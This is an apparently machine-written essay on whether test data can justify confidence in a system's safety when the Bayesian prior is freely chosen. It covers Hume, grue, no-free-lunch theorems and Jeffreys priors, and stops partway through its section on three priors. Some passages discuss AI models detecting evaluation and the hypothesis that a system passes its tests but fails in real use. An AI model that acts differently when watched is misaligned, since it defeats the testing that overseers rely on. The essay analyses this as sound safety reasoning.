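# Can evaluation data justify confidence when the choice of prior is free?

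## Tests, priors and the step from tested to untested cases

Engineers, regulators and AI developers often judge a system by testing it and counting the failures. The recorded results, whether from before release or from use, are its evaluation data. Suppose a system has passed all 1,000 of its tests. How confident can anyone reasonably be that it will work the next time somebody relies on it, or the next million times? Any answer has to go beyond the data, which cover only the 1,000 past tests. Probability theory has exact rules for how test results should change an opinion. Applying them requires a starting opinion, called the prior, and the rules put almost no limits on what it can be.

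Engineers and AI developers routinely draw conclusions about untested cases from tested ones. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes a well-established method, common in mechanical and electrical engineering, for calculating how many tests without a failure would demonstrate a given reliability with a given confidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the same kind of reasoning among the arguments that AI developers use in safety cases, which are documents arguing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In one of its examples, people have used two earlier versions of a language model safely for over a year, the new version meets or exceeds their safety benchmarks, and the developer infers that the new version is safe too. The paper warns that confidence in such an argument depends on how well the test conditions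 represent and cover the conditions of use, and that induction cannot guarantee future behaviour.

### Hume's argument

Hume warned about induction in the eighteenth century, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*. He asks what argument leads from the fact that bread has nourished me in the past to the conclusion that similar-looking bread will nourish me tomorrow. He allows two kinds of reasoning. Demonstrative reasoning, as in geometry, cannot supply the argument, because it establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. Reasoning from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using it to prove that assumption is circular.

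As with the bread, a tested system could pass a thousand times and then fail without contradiction. Arguing that most systems with clean test records have gone on to work well requires the same kind of step that needed support, from observed systems to an unobserved one.

Scholars disagree about how much Hume meant to conclude. He accepted that people draw such inferences and attributed them to custom. The reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* also cautions against equating "demonstrative" with "deductive". A valid deduction can end in "the next use will succeed" if one of its premises is that the next use resembles the tests. Hume's argument rules out reaching that conclusion by reasoning that does not depend on experience. So a deductive proof that a system is safe remains possible, but it rests on an inductive assumption, meaning one that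 links observed cases to unobserved ones and is not implied by the data.

The same entry points to a gap in Hume's argument. Hume shows that no demonstration can establish that the next piece of bread *will* nourish, but this leaves open whether one can establish that it *very probably* will. Attempts to use that gap lead to the theory of probability.

### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for credences. One is coherence, which requires credences to obey the axioms of probability: no credence is negative, the credences in a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. A standard argument for coherence uses bets. Someone with credence 0.75 in a proposition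 and 0.30 in its negation should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. The two bets cost $105 together and exactly one will return $100, so this person loses $5 whatever happens.

The other norm, conditionalisation, is a rule for changing credences. When a person learns some evidence and nothing else, their new credence in a hypothesis should equal their old credence in it given that evidence. To apply the rule, they set their credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero and scale up the rest in proportion.

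Three more terms describe an update. The prior is the set of probabilities that an assessor assigns to the hypotheses before seeing the data in question. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that the assessor then observed. The posterior is the set of probabilities after updating. For two rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E, Bayes' rule connects them:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

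In words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. The data enter only through that ratio.

Suppose the chance of failure on each test is 1 in 1,000 under hypothesis H₁ and 1 in 100 under H₂. A clean run of 1,000 independent tests has probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.37, under H₁ and 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.00004, under H₂, a ratio of roughly 8,500. Two assessors can both apply Bayes' rule correctly to this result and still disagree. One who began with even odds now favours H₁ by about 8,500 to 1, while one who began at a million to one against H₁ still favours H₂ by about 117 to 1.

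The likelihood ratio quickly approaches 1 when the rival hypotheses propose rates that are both low and close together. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses for a 520-prompt AI benchmark: that harmful outputs occur once in 1,000 prompts, and that they occur once in 2,000. Finding no harmful outputs multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 0.77, which is very weak evidence against it.

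### A thousand tests under a uniform prior

Real assessors weigh more than two hypotheses. Let the failure probability *p* be the chance that the system fails on one use drawn from its conditions of use. It could be anything from 0 to 1, and the simplest prior spreads credence evenly over that range. Pierre-Simon Laplace used this uniform prior to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, and *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) sets out the calculation.

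The likelihood of 1,000 independent passes is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Multiplying by the flat prior and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives a posterior density of 1,001 × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is concentrated near zero. The chance that the next use fails is the average of *p* under this density, which is 1/1002. The credence that *p* lies below some value *b* is 1 − (1 − *b*)¹⁰⁰¹. This equals 0.95 when *b* ≈ 0.003, so the assessor is 95% confident that the system fails on fewer than 3 uses in 1,000. That bound is less reassuring over a long run of use, because the same posterior gives a chance of 1001/2001, almost exactly one half, that the next 1,000 uses all go well.

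The uniform prior also gives zero credence to the hypothesis that the system never fails (*p* = 0 exactly), and no number of passes can change that. In 1939 the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts half of the credence on this hypothesis and spreads the other half evenly. After the same 1,000 passes, an assessor using his prior has credence 1001/1002 that the system will never fail, and puts the chance of failure on the next use at about one in a million, roughly a thousandth of the estimate under the uniform prior. Costa judges the weight Jeffreys puts on *p* = 0 to be arbitrary and impossible to infer from the data.

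### What a safety claim has to specify

A safety claim states that the probability of a specified failure, in specified conditions of use, is below a stated bound. Changing the failure, the conditions or the bound can change whether the claim is true. What counts as a failure depends on the scoring. Kaur points out that a stricter judge who also flags borderline outputs will record a higher failure rate for the same model.

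The conditions of use matter just as much. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, insist that reliability belongs to a product working in a particular environment rather than to a program alone, and note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about AI. Tests of an automated car cover certain roads, weather and traffic, and a conclusion about other conditions needs further evidence, so the paper treats the domain as part of the claim.

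The bound also needs a unit. For the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, Littlewood and Strigini suggest the probability of failure on demand, since the system acts only when something else has gone wrong. For flight controls, a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. Some bounds are far too strict to establish with 1,000 tests. Civil aircraft, for example, are required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, which corresponds to about a one in ten chance of a single such failure across 1,000 aircraft in 30 years.

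### Two places where a prior enters

The figure of 1/1002 depends on two separate opinions that the assessor held before seeing any result. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), an assessor needs both beliefs about which values of the failure probability are likely and a statistical model of how successes and failures come about.

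Disagreement about the value can be large. Salako and Zhao compare three assessors whose priors all have the same average failure probability, 1 in 10,000. Their credences that the system's failure probability is no higher than that range from 0.60 to 0.83. But if the tests are independent and all share one failure probability, each of these assessors grows steadily more confident as the system passes more tests.

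The other opinion is that a single fixed failure probability governs both the tests and later use. The calculation with the uniform prior gave this credence 1. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* presents equal probability of failure on every run as the simple approach, and Salako and Zhao call any such model "necessarily a postulate".

A small doubt about whether the tests were independent can greatly reduce the confidence they justify. Suppose an assessor gives probability 0.05 to the possibility that the 1,000 tests were in effect one test repeated, so that a system with failure probability *p* passes them all with probability 1 − *p*. With a uniform prior on *p*, the probability of passing every test is 1/2 on that hypothesis and only 1/1001 if the tests were independent. If the system passes them all, Bayes' rule raises the 5% doubt to 96%, and the probability that a new use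 fails is about 0.32 instead of 0.001. The increase is so large partly because the uniform prior makes a long run of independent passes improbable. For an assessor who already expected about one failure in 10,000 uses, the same doubt would rise only from 5% to 5.5%.

Even for assessors of that kind, Salako and Zhao find that worst-case confidence can eventually fall as clean tests accumulate. They allow 5% credence that successive results are positively correlated and 5% that they are negatively correlated, then compute the lowest confidence compatible with those beliefs. With more clean tests, this confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. The least favourable prior changes with the number of tests, so no single assessor has to follow that path. But the fall occurs whenever the assessor allows any credence in positive correlation, since an unreliable system can then pass any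 number of tests.

Correlation among the tests is only part of the difficulty. The likelihood of the data is (1 − *p*-test)¹⁰⁰⁰, where *p*-test is the failure probability under test. It does not depend on *p*-use, the failure probability in use. The assessor can therefore learn about *p*-use from the tests only if the prior already connects the two quantities. With a uniform prior on each, the next use fails with probability 1/1002 if the prior makes them equal. If the prior makes them independent, that probability is 1/2, as it was before the first test, and a million more tests would not change it.

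This makes doubt about the link harder to resolve than doubt about the value. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, put the general point in terms of identification. When two accounts agree on everything observable but disagree about the matter of interest, more observations of the same kind cannot decide between them. A prior may select one account, but the observations have not identified it as the correct one.

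There are ordinary reasons to doubt that results on tested cases carry over to untested ones. Developers may have tuned a system to pass the test, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* notes. An AI model may also be able to tell when it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures whether models can distinguish evaluation data from records of real use when prompted to do so. This ability does not prove that a model behaves differently in the two settings, but it removes one reason for assuming that it cannot. Delayed-failure hypotheses are the extreme case, since they predict success in every test so far and failure afterwards or elsewhere. Statisticians usually express the opposite judgement, that the cases are alike, as exchangeability, which means that the probability of a series of results does not depend on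 their order.

### What it means for the prior to be free

The choice of prior is free in the sense that coherence alone rules out no prior over contingent hypotheses, which are true in some possible circumstances and false in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a hundred observed ravens, all black. Depending on which coherent prior one starts with, credence that the next raven is black should then rise, stay the same or fall. Under at least one coherent prior, the posterior never generalises from data.

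Some philosophers would add requirements. Regularity requires a credence above zero in every logically consistent proposition, which would rule out the uniform prior because it assigns zero credence to *p* = 0. This requirement is contested, and it leaves open how to divide the positive credences. The Principal Principle says that credence in an outcome, given a hypothesis about its chance, should equal that chance. This is why all the assessors above could agree on the likelihood (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ for independent tests, but the principle does not constrain how they spread their credence over *p*.

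Costa, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, argues that Hume's problem disappears if induction is understood as keeping one's credences coherent as evidence comes in. That is a good account of how to update. But Laplace's assessor and Jeffreys's are both coherent, and their answers differ by a factor of a thousand, so coherence gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Subjective Bayesians hold that every coherent prior is permissible. Objective Bayesians require a prior to be unbiased as well as coherent, which for them means at least spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

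## Why a prior can be found for any conclusion

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls the subjective position the "Bayesian establishment view". On this view, evidence justifies a conclusion only relative to a prior, and nobody can justify the prior absolutely. This is a large concession, because a short calculation shows that for almost any test record and any desired level of confidence in a system, some coherent prior yields that confidence from that record.

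### Working backwards from the conclusion

Suppose that H₁ and H₂ both give the observed data E a probability above zero, and that an assessor divides all credence between them. The assessor wants to end with credence *r* in H₁, where *r* is any number strictly between 0 and 1. Since posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, the assessor only has to divide:

prior odds = [*r* / (1 − *r*)] ÷ [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

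The result is a positive, finite number, so it corresponds to a coherent prior, with a credence between 0 and 1 in H₁ and the remainder in H₂. Updating on E multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which gives exactly *r*. The same method works for a longer list of hypotheses if each one gets a prior proportional to its desired posterior divided by its likelihood.

Take 1,000 independent tests without a failure. Let the failure probability be 0.0001 under the safer hypothesis and 0.01 under the other. The clean record has probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.905, under the safer hypothesis and 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.000043, under its rival. The likelihood ratio is about 21,000, which is strong evidence by most standards. An assessor who would like to remain undecided needs prior odds of 1 to 21,000, or a credence of about 0.00005 in the safer hypothesis. Other conclusions need other starting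 points:

| Credence wanted in the safer hypothesis after 1,000 passes | Prior credence that produces it |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0047 |
| 0.9 | 0.00043 |
| 0.5 | 0.000048 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000053 |
| 0.01 | 0.00000048 |

An optimist can also choose a prior to suit their conclusion. Suppose the system fails 10 of its 1,000 tests, the rate expected under the worse hypothesis. The likelihood ratio then favours that hypothesis by about 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1. A developer who started with odds of 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of the safer hypothesis can still be 95% confident in it without breaking any rule of probability.

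The construction has limits. If a hypothesis gives the data probability zero, updating eliminates it, so a single failure refutes the claim that a system never fails. A prior chosen to support a conclusion from one data set may also lead to a very different conclusion once more data arrive. The assessor who was undecided after 1,000 passes will favour the safer hypothesis by 21,000 to 1 after another 1,000 passes. More testing helps here because the two hypotheses predict different pass rates, and it would help much less if those rates were similar.

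### Grue emeralds and delayed failures

In 1874 the logician W. S. Jevons warned that an apparent law can hold without exception up to a certain point and then suddenly break down. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, cites him as one of many who had noticed that a pattern can continue in more than one way. The best-known version of the problem comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the predicate *grue*. For some future time *t*, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*.

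An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined by some future time *t*, or blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. A simple rule of induction says that if all observed emeralds have some property, then probably all emeralds have it. Applied to "green", the rule predicts that emeralds first examined after *t* will be green. Applied to "grue", it predicts that they will be blue. *Again With the Grue!* (Roberts 2014) points out that past observations always contain indefinitely many patterns, which cannot logically all continue. So even if we could answer Hume and justify extending past patterns, we would still not know which ones to extend.

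The counterpart in testing is a delayed-failure hypothesis, D, under which a system passes its first 1,000 tests and fails every time after that. S is the hypothesis that the system fails on each use with probability 0.0001. A clean record of 1,000 tests has probability 1 under D and 0.905 under S, so the likelihood ratio is 1.1, slightly in favour of D, and the tests barely change the odds. An assessor who started with credence 0.01 in D and 0.99 in S now has credence 0.011 in D, and expects the next use to fail with a probability of about 0.011, more than 100 times the failure probability under S.

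One more test would refute D. But the assessor can also entertain a hypothesis on which failures begin after test 1,001, another on which they begin after test 1,002, and so on. A single prior cannot give substantial credence to all of them, because the total may not exceed 1, so a long test record is some evidence against triggers that depend on the number of tests. It is no evidence against a trigger that depends on the setting, such as the hypothesis that the system passes whenever someone tests it and fails in real use. A clean record of any length has probability 1 under both this hypothesis and the hypothesis that the system never fails, so even a million passes would leave the odds between them unchanged.

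### A prior that learns nothing

An assessor who wants to avoid favouring green over grue without a reason might treat every possible sequence of results as equally likely, but then past results would not change the probability that the next test is a pass. There are 2¹⁰⁰¹ possible sequences of passes and failures in 1,001 tests, so each has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹. Exactly two begin with 1,000 passes, one ending in a pass and the other in a failure. These are equally probable, so after 1,000 passes the probability of another pass is 1/2, as it was before the first test and would be after a million passes.

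Spreading credence evenly over sequences of results gives a different prior from Laplace's, which was even over values of the failure probability, although people call both uniform. It gives the same predictions as certainty that each result is the toss of a fair coin. A rule to spread credence evenly therefore needs to specify what to spread it over, which is a difficulty for the principle of indifference.

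The choice of prior is directly connected to grue. Suppose someone swaps the words "pass" and "fail" for test 1,001 only. If the assessor's prior treats the old and new descriptions alike, then "1,000 passes followed by a pass" must have the same probability as "1,000 passes followed by a failure". The probability of a pass on test 1,001 is then 1/2, even after 1,000 passes. To learn anything from a clean record, an assessor has to treat the ordinary description differently from at least some of its grue-like counterparts.

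Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, trace the observation that some uniform priors prevent learning back at least to George Boole in 1854. They also cite Rudolf Carnap, who rejected such a prior because adopting it means never letting past experience influence expectations. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz adds that the prior is heavily biased, though it looks neutral. Extended to infinite sequences, it gives probability 1 to those that no computer program could generate and in which half the results are failures in the long run, so someone who adopts it starts out certain that there is no pattern to find.

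### What the no-free-lunch theorems establish

The computer scientist David Wolpert extended this result from a single prior to every learning algorithm, by which he means any rule that takes a set of data and returns predictions about cases outside it. His result, summarised in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), is that all algorithms perform equally well under a uniform distribution over learning problems.

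Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example in which someone predicts each morning for three days whether their breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of earlier days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all the histories are equally probable, each rule has an expected error rate of 1/2, the same as guessing.

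A variant of the example more closely resembles the gap between tested and untested conditions. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and the kind fully determines whether the bowl is tasty. Someone has tried six kinds and disliked them all, which leaves four possible outcomes for the other two. Any prediction about those two is right about both in one case, right about one in two cases, and wrong about both in one case.

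Wolpert applies his argument to cross-validation, the practice of comparing learning methods by their errors on data held back from training. He imagines a scientist who always picks the method with the most errors on the held-back data. Over all possible problems, weighted by the size of the win, this scientist does better as often as a colleague who uses ordinary cross-validation. Wolpert concedes that it is hard to imagine anyone preferring the perverse procedure. But he argues that the universal preference for the ordinary one must correspond to some prior, which is very hard to write down and which nobody debates. Anyone who picks the AI system with the best score on a hidden test set relies on the same preference.

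Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that the equivalence of all algorithms follows from an assumption nobody has reason to accept, namely that every way of labelling the unseen cases is equally probable. Under that assumption, each unseen case is a coin toss whatever the data were. The theorem therefore compares learning methods where there is nothing to learn, so they all perform equally well. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the same explanation and concludes that learning is possible only if one excludes such artificial cases.

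Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions, and does not advocate it. Another version of his theorem averages over the distributions themselves. If one algorithm beats another under some of them, it does correspondingly worse under the rest. He argues that anyone who uses an algorithm therefore still has to argue for a distribution that suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over distributions brings back the same unsupported uniform weighting one level up, and that Wolpert has to defend it. They also question what a probability distribution over learning problems could be. If it is somebody's credence, it needs a justification like any other prior, and they see little reason to believe that a physical chance process generates learning problems.

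They do accept a weaker claim, which needs no uniform distribution. For every rule that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such rule does well. For example, a rule that predicts a pass after any long run of passes does badly on a system that fails from test 1,001 onwards, while a rule that predicts exactly that change gets every result right. Any fixed procedure for turning test results into predictions is therefore biased towards some kinds of situation, and test results alone cannot justify that bias.

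Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this is less damaging than it sounds, because many standard methods require the user to supply a model as well as data. For conditionalisation, that model is the prior. If the prior expresses what the assessor really believes, then according to those beliefs Bayesian prediction is the best available, and doing the reverse would be foolish. Choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors from a given class has a similar defence. If the class is not too complex and there is enough independent data from one source, this method comes close to the best classifier in the class, while choosing the one with the most errors comes close to the worst.

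This is a good defence of the methods, and it refutes the idea that cross-validation and its opposite are equally sensible. But as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge, it leaves the user to justify the model, and trying to do so eventually leads back to Hume's problem of induction. An assessor of the tested system can defend updating on the 1,000 passes and still have no defence of the prior.

### Priors chosen after seeing the results

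An assessor can choose a prior that exactly offsets 21,000-to-1 evidence only if they know the evidence will be that strong. Someone who fixes a prior before the tests cannot tailor it to the result. Several familiar remedies deal only with hindsight, which is a separate problem from the freedom to choose a prior.

The simplest safeguard is registration in advance. The assessor registers the prior and the planned analysis with someone else before testing begins, and can no longer adjust them to suit the outcome. But registration doesn't restrict what assessors can register. One may register a credence of 0.5 in the safer hypothesis and another 0.00005, and both can keep to their plans.

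Predictive checks test whether the observed data are the kind that the prior led one to expect. A related measure is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the prior gave to the data. It is the average of the hypotheses' likelihoods, weighted by their prior credences. For the prior that leaves the assessor undecided after 1,000 passes, the marginal likelihood is about 0.000086, or 1 in 11,600. For a prior with even odds, it is 0.45, more than 5,000 times higher. A reviewer who saw these numbers would want to know why the assessor started with a prior that made the actual result so improbable.

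Hindsight can inflate these scores. Once the results are in, anybody can write down a prior that puts all its credence on exactly the record that occurred, which gives it a marginal likelihood of 1. So the scores mean most for priors registered beforehand. Wolpert objects more broadly to arguments that use such scores to show that probability theory itself favours simple models. He holds that they hide an assumption about the prior over problems, and that by redefining the models one could use the same reasoning to rank any algorithm above any other.

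None of these remedies can settle a disagreement about untested cases between people who fixed their priors in advance. Suppose one assessor registers a prior that assigns probability 1 to S, the hypothesis of a constant failure probability of 0.0001. Another assigns probability 0.5 to S and 0.5 to the hypothesis that the system passes every test and fails in use. After 1,000 passes, the first prior has a marginal likelihood of 0.905 and the second has 0.952. The second prior scores slightly better, and under it the probability of failure on the next real use is about 0.52. A predictive check would find nothing wrong with either prior, since a clean record was likely under both. Any two priors that assign the same probabilities to the test results will get identical scores, however much they differ about what happens after the tests.

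### Are delayed-failure hypotheses too artificial to matter?

Most people at first think grue is a cheat, because its definition mentions a particular time and joins two colours, whereas "green" is simply a colour. Similarly, nobody seriously expects a system to break down because it has reached test number 1,001.

Goodman replied that whether a predicate mentions a date depends on which words are basic. A thing is *bleen* if it is examined before *t* and is blue, or is not examined before *t* and is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise. Similarly, if we swap the labels for test results from result 1,001 onwards, a delayed-failure system gets the same label every time, and a reliable system's label changes. Objecting to a hypothesis because it mentions a date therefore assumes, without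 argument, that our own vocabulary is the right one.

Richard Swinburne replied that we can tell whether a thing is green without knowing the time, but not whether it is grue. Likewise, an engineer can see that a program has crashed without knowing how many tests came before. This does separate the two vocabularies, but it is less clear why the world should be more likely to stay constant in the one that is easier for us to apply.

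Norton argues that the symmetry is perfect only if we also redescribe everything else in grue-like terms. The two descriptions may then be two ways of stating the same facts, or they may differ in a way that nobody could express. Either way, no theory of induction should be expected to choose between them. Ordinarily, other facts break the symmetry, and a theory of induction can use them. On his view, Goodman's argument mainly undermines the crude rule of extending any pattern in any vocabulary.

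This seems right, and it matches what engineers do. They have good reason to doubt that a program will change after 1,000 runs if it contains no counter or clock and keeps nothing from one run to the next, and good reason to expect a change if it depends on a licence that expires in March. But this information comes from outside the pass record, and it supports a prediction only with further assumptions about how programs and machines behave. Norton treats the question of how well theories of induction use such facts as part of the old problem of induction.

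Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, finds that philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention to Goodman's own solution, which appeals to the history of our language. People have often used "green" in successful predictions and have never used "grue", so "green" is *entrenched* and we may project it onto new cases. Goodman meant this as an account of which inductions people count as valid, not as a proof that those inductions will succeed. Treating past success as a reason to expect more of it would be another induction of the kind Hume questioned.

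John Maynard Keynes and Carnap tried to fix priors from the logical form of hypotheses, which would avoid appealing to history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) reports that most people in the field now consider the core idea fatally flawed, partly because it assigns unreasonable priors in particular cases. The grue example suggests why form is not enough, since "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same form. Roberts thinks the field gave up on formal approaches too soon. His solution treats all predicates alike and relies on the statistical syllogism, an inference from "most Fs are G" and "x is an F" to "x is more likely G than not". He allows that the inference fails when we have reason to think x is less likely to be G than other Fs are. That exception matters a great deal in testing, because an assessor often knows of some way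 in which real use differs from the tests.

Entrenchment counts against a breakdown at exactly test 1,001, but much less against the hypothesis that a system passes its tests and fails in use. "In testing" and "in service" are well-entrenched terms in engineering, and systems have often behaved differently in the two settings. An assessor may still judge such a failure very unlikely, but the clean record cannot support that judgement. Every clean record has a probability of 1 under this hypothesis, so none can lower the credence in it. Anyone who ends up putting the chance of failure on the next use below 1 in 10,000 must therefore have given this hypothesis less credence than that before the first test.

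## Priors fixed by indifference and invariance

Objective Bayesians want a rule that fixes the prior, so that an assessor cannot pick one to suit a conclusion. The oldest candidate is the principle of indifference, under which alternatives should get equal credence if nothing we know favours any of them over the others. For a die that looks symmetrical, this means a credence of 1/6 in rolling a six. Keynes named the principle in 1921, although he was critical of it.

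### The cube factory

The principle of indifference gives no answer until someone has listed the alternatives, and different lists can give different answers. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Laws and Symmetry*, illustrates this with a factory that makes cubes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) retells the example with convenient numbers. We know only that the cubes have sides of up to 1 foot, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1/2 foot. Spreading credence evenly over lengths gives 1/2. But a cube has a side of at most 1/2 foot exactly when its volume is at most 1/8 of a cubic foot, and spreading credence evenly over volumes gives 1/8. Using the area of a face gives 1/4, and nobody can coherently hold all three credences in the same event.

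The same thing happens with failure probabilities. Laplace's assessor spreads credence evenly over *p*, the chance of failure on one use. Suppose a colleague with the same information thinks in batches of 1,000 uses and spreads credence evenly over (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, the chance that a whole batch has no failures. After both see 1,000 passes, Laplace's assessor puts the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 uses at about 1/2. The colleague puts it at 1/3, because under a uniform prior the probability of another success after *N* successes in a row is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is 2/3 after one good batch.

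Most writers on such paradoxes say that the problem is not well posed until someone specifies which variable to treat evenly. Van Fraassen replies that this abandons the principle, since its whole purpose was to supply that information. Roger White has a better defence, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology. The principle applies only where our evidence really is balanced. To generate the paradox, we have to judge that it is balanced both between equal intervals of length and between equal intervals of volume. White argues that these judgements contradict each other even before we assign any credences, so at least one is wrong. If so, the principle itself is consistent. But an assessor still needs some way to tell which judgement is wrong, and it is hard to see how ignorance about the factory could help.

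### Invariance and Jeffreys' prior

One way to repair the principle is to find a rule that gives the same answer whichever variable we use, a requirement called invariance. Harold Jeffreys proposed such a rule in 1946. This rule is separate from his earlier suggestion of putting half the credence on *p* = 0.

Jeffreys' rule starts from the test and measures how much a result would reveal about *p*. Let *x* be 1 if a test fails and 0 if it passes. The logarithm of the likelihood is *x* ln *p* + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope shows how strongly the result favours slightly higher values of *p* over slightly lower ones. The slope is 1/*p* after a failure and −1/(1 − *p*) after a pass. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope, weighted by the probability of each result:

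I(*p*) = *p* × 1/*p*² + (1 − *p*) × 1/(1 − *p*)² = 1 / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

Jeffreys' rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. For one test, that square root is 1/√[*p*(1 − *p*)]. The area under this curve from 0 to 1 is π, so dividing by π gives a proper probability density, called Beta(1/2, 1/2). Beta(*a*, *b*) has a density proportional to *p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹, so the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Planning 1,000 tests instead of one multiplies the information by 1,000 for every value of *p*, which leaves the Jeffreys prior unchanged.

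Now describe the system with some other variable φ, where φ is a smooth one-to-one function of *p*. The slope with respect to φ is the slope with respect to *p* times d*p*/dφ. Squaring, averaging and taking the square root gives:

√I(φ) = √I(*p*) × |d*p*/dφ|

Any probability density changes by this same factor, |d*p*/dφ|, when we rewrite it in a new variable φ. We therefore get the same prior whether we apply Jeffreys' rule to φ directly or apply it to *p* and then translate. The rule "make the density flat" usually gives different priors in the two cases, because a density that is flat in *p* becomes |d*p*/dφ| in φ, which is usually not flat.

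For example, if *p* = sin²φ, with φ running from 0 to 90 degrees, the Fisher information for φ is constant, so Jeffreys' prior is flat in φ. A failure probability below 0.01 corresponds to an angle below 5.74 degrees, so Jeffreys' prior gives it a credence of 5.74/90, or about 0.064, while the uniform prior on *p* gives it 0.01. Laplace's assessor and the colleague who thinks in batches would agree if they both applied Jeffreys' rule to the results of individual tests.

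### Transformation groups, maximum entropy and reference priors

Jaynes instead asked which changes would leave an assessor facing essentially the same problem, and required the prior to stay the same under all of them. Mathematicians call such a set of changes a transformation group. For instance, if the unit of measurement is irrelevant, multiplying every length by a constant should leave the prior unchanged. The only density with this property is flat in the logarithm of the length, so the interval from 1 to 2 gets as much credence as the interval from 2 to 4.

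This works well on a variant of the cube problem. Suppose we know only that a square has a side between 1 and 4 cm. A prior flat in length gives probability 1/3 to a side below 2 cm, while a prior flat in area gives it 1/5. The logarithmic prior gives 1/2 whether we work with lengths or areas, because squaring a length doubles its logarithm and the factor of 2 cancels. To use the method, we must know which changes are irrelevant, and Jaynes did not think ignorance could supply this knowledge. He wrote, in a passage that van Fraassen quotes, that "complete ignorance" is too vague to define a mathematical problem.

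Jaynes also advocated maximum entropy, which lets an assessor use partial knowledge. The entropy of a set of probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which is higher when the probabilities are more even. The assessor adopts the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what they know. Suppose each use of a system ends in no fault, a minor fault or a serious fault, with severity scores of 0, 1 and 2. If the assessor knows nothing else, each outcome gets a probability of 1/3. If they also know that the average score is 0.1, the probabilities are 0.908, 0.084 and 0.008.

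This method needs a list of outcomes and a set of constraints, and the resulting prior depends on both. In the example without a known cost, dividing serious faults into two kinds raises their total probability from 1/3 to 1/2. When there are infinitely many outcomes, some constraint has to come from background knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no general theory for choosing it.

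Maximum entropy can also prevent learning. If we apply it to whole sequences of test results without any constraint, we get the prior under which every sequence is equally likely, and past results don't change our predictions. If we add only the constraint that the expected failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the results are independent, each with that chance of failure, so even 1,000 passes don't change the prediction for the next test.

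The statistician José Bernardo's reference priors are derived from a statistical model and a planned experiment. The assessor chooses the prior under which data from many repetitions of the experiment would be expected to change their credences most. For a fixed number of pass/fail tests with one unknown failure probability, this is again Jeffreys' prior. When there are several unknowns, the assessor must also rank them by importance, and the method deals with them in that order. According to Berger, Bernardo and Sun, this avoids known problems such as marginalisation paradoxes, in which two apparently sound ways of calculating the same posterior disagree.

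### Three "uninformative" priors after 1,000 passes

The uniform prior, Jeffreys' prior, and the log-uniform prior have all been called uninformative. The log-uniform prior is flat in the logarithm of the failure probability *p* and needs a lowest value, which can be set to one in a billion. Suppose an assessor applies each prior to 1,000 independent passes, with *p* constant throughout.

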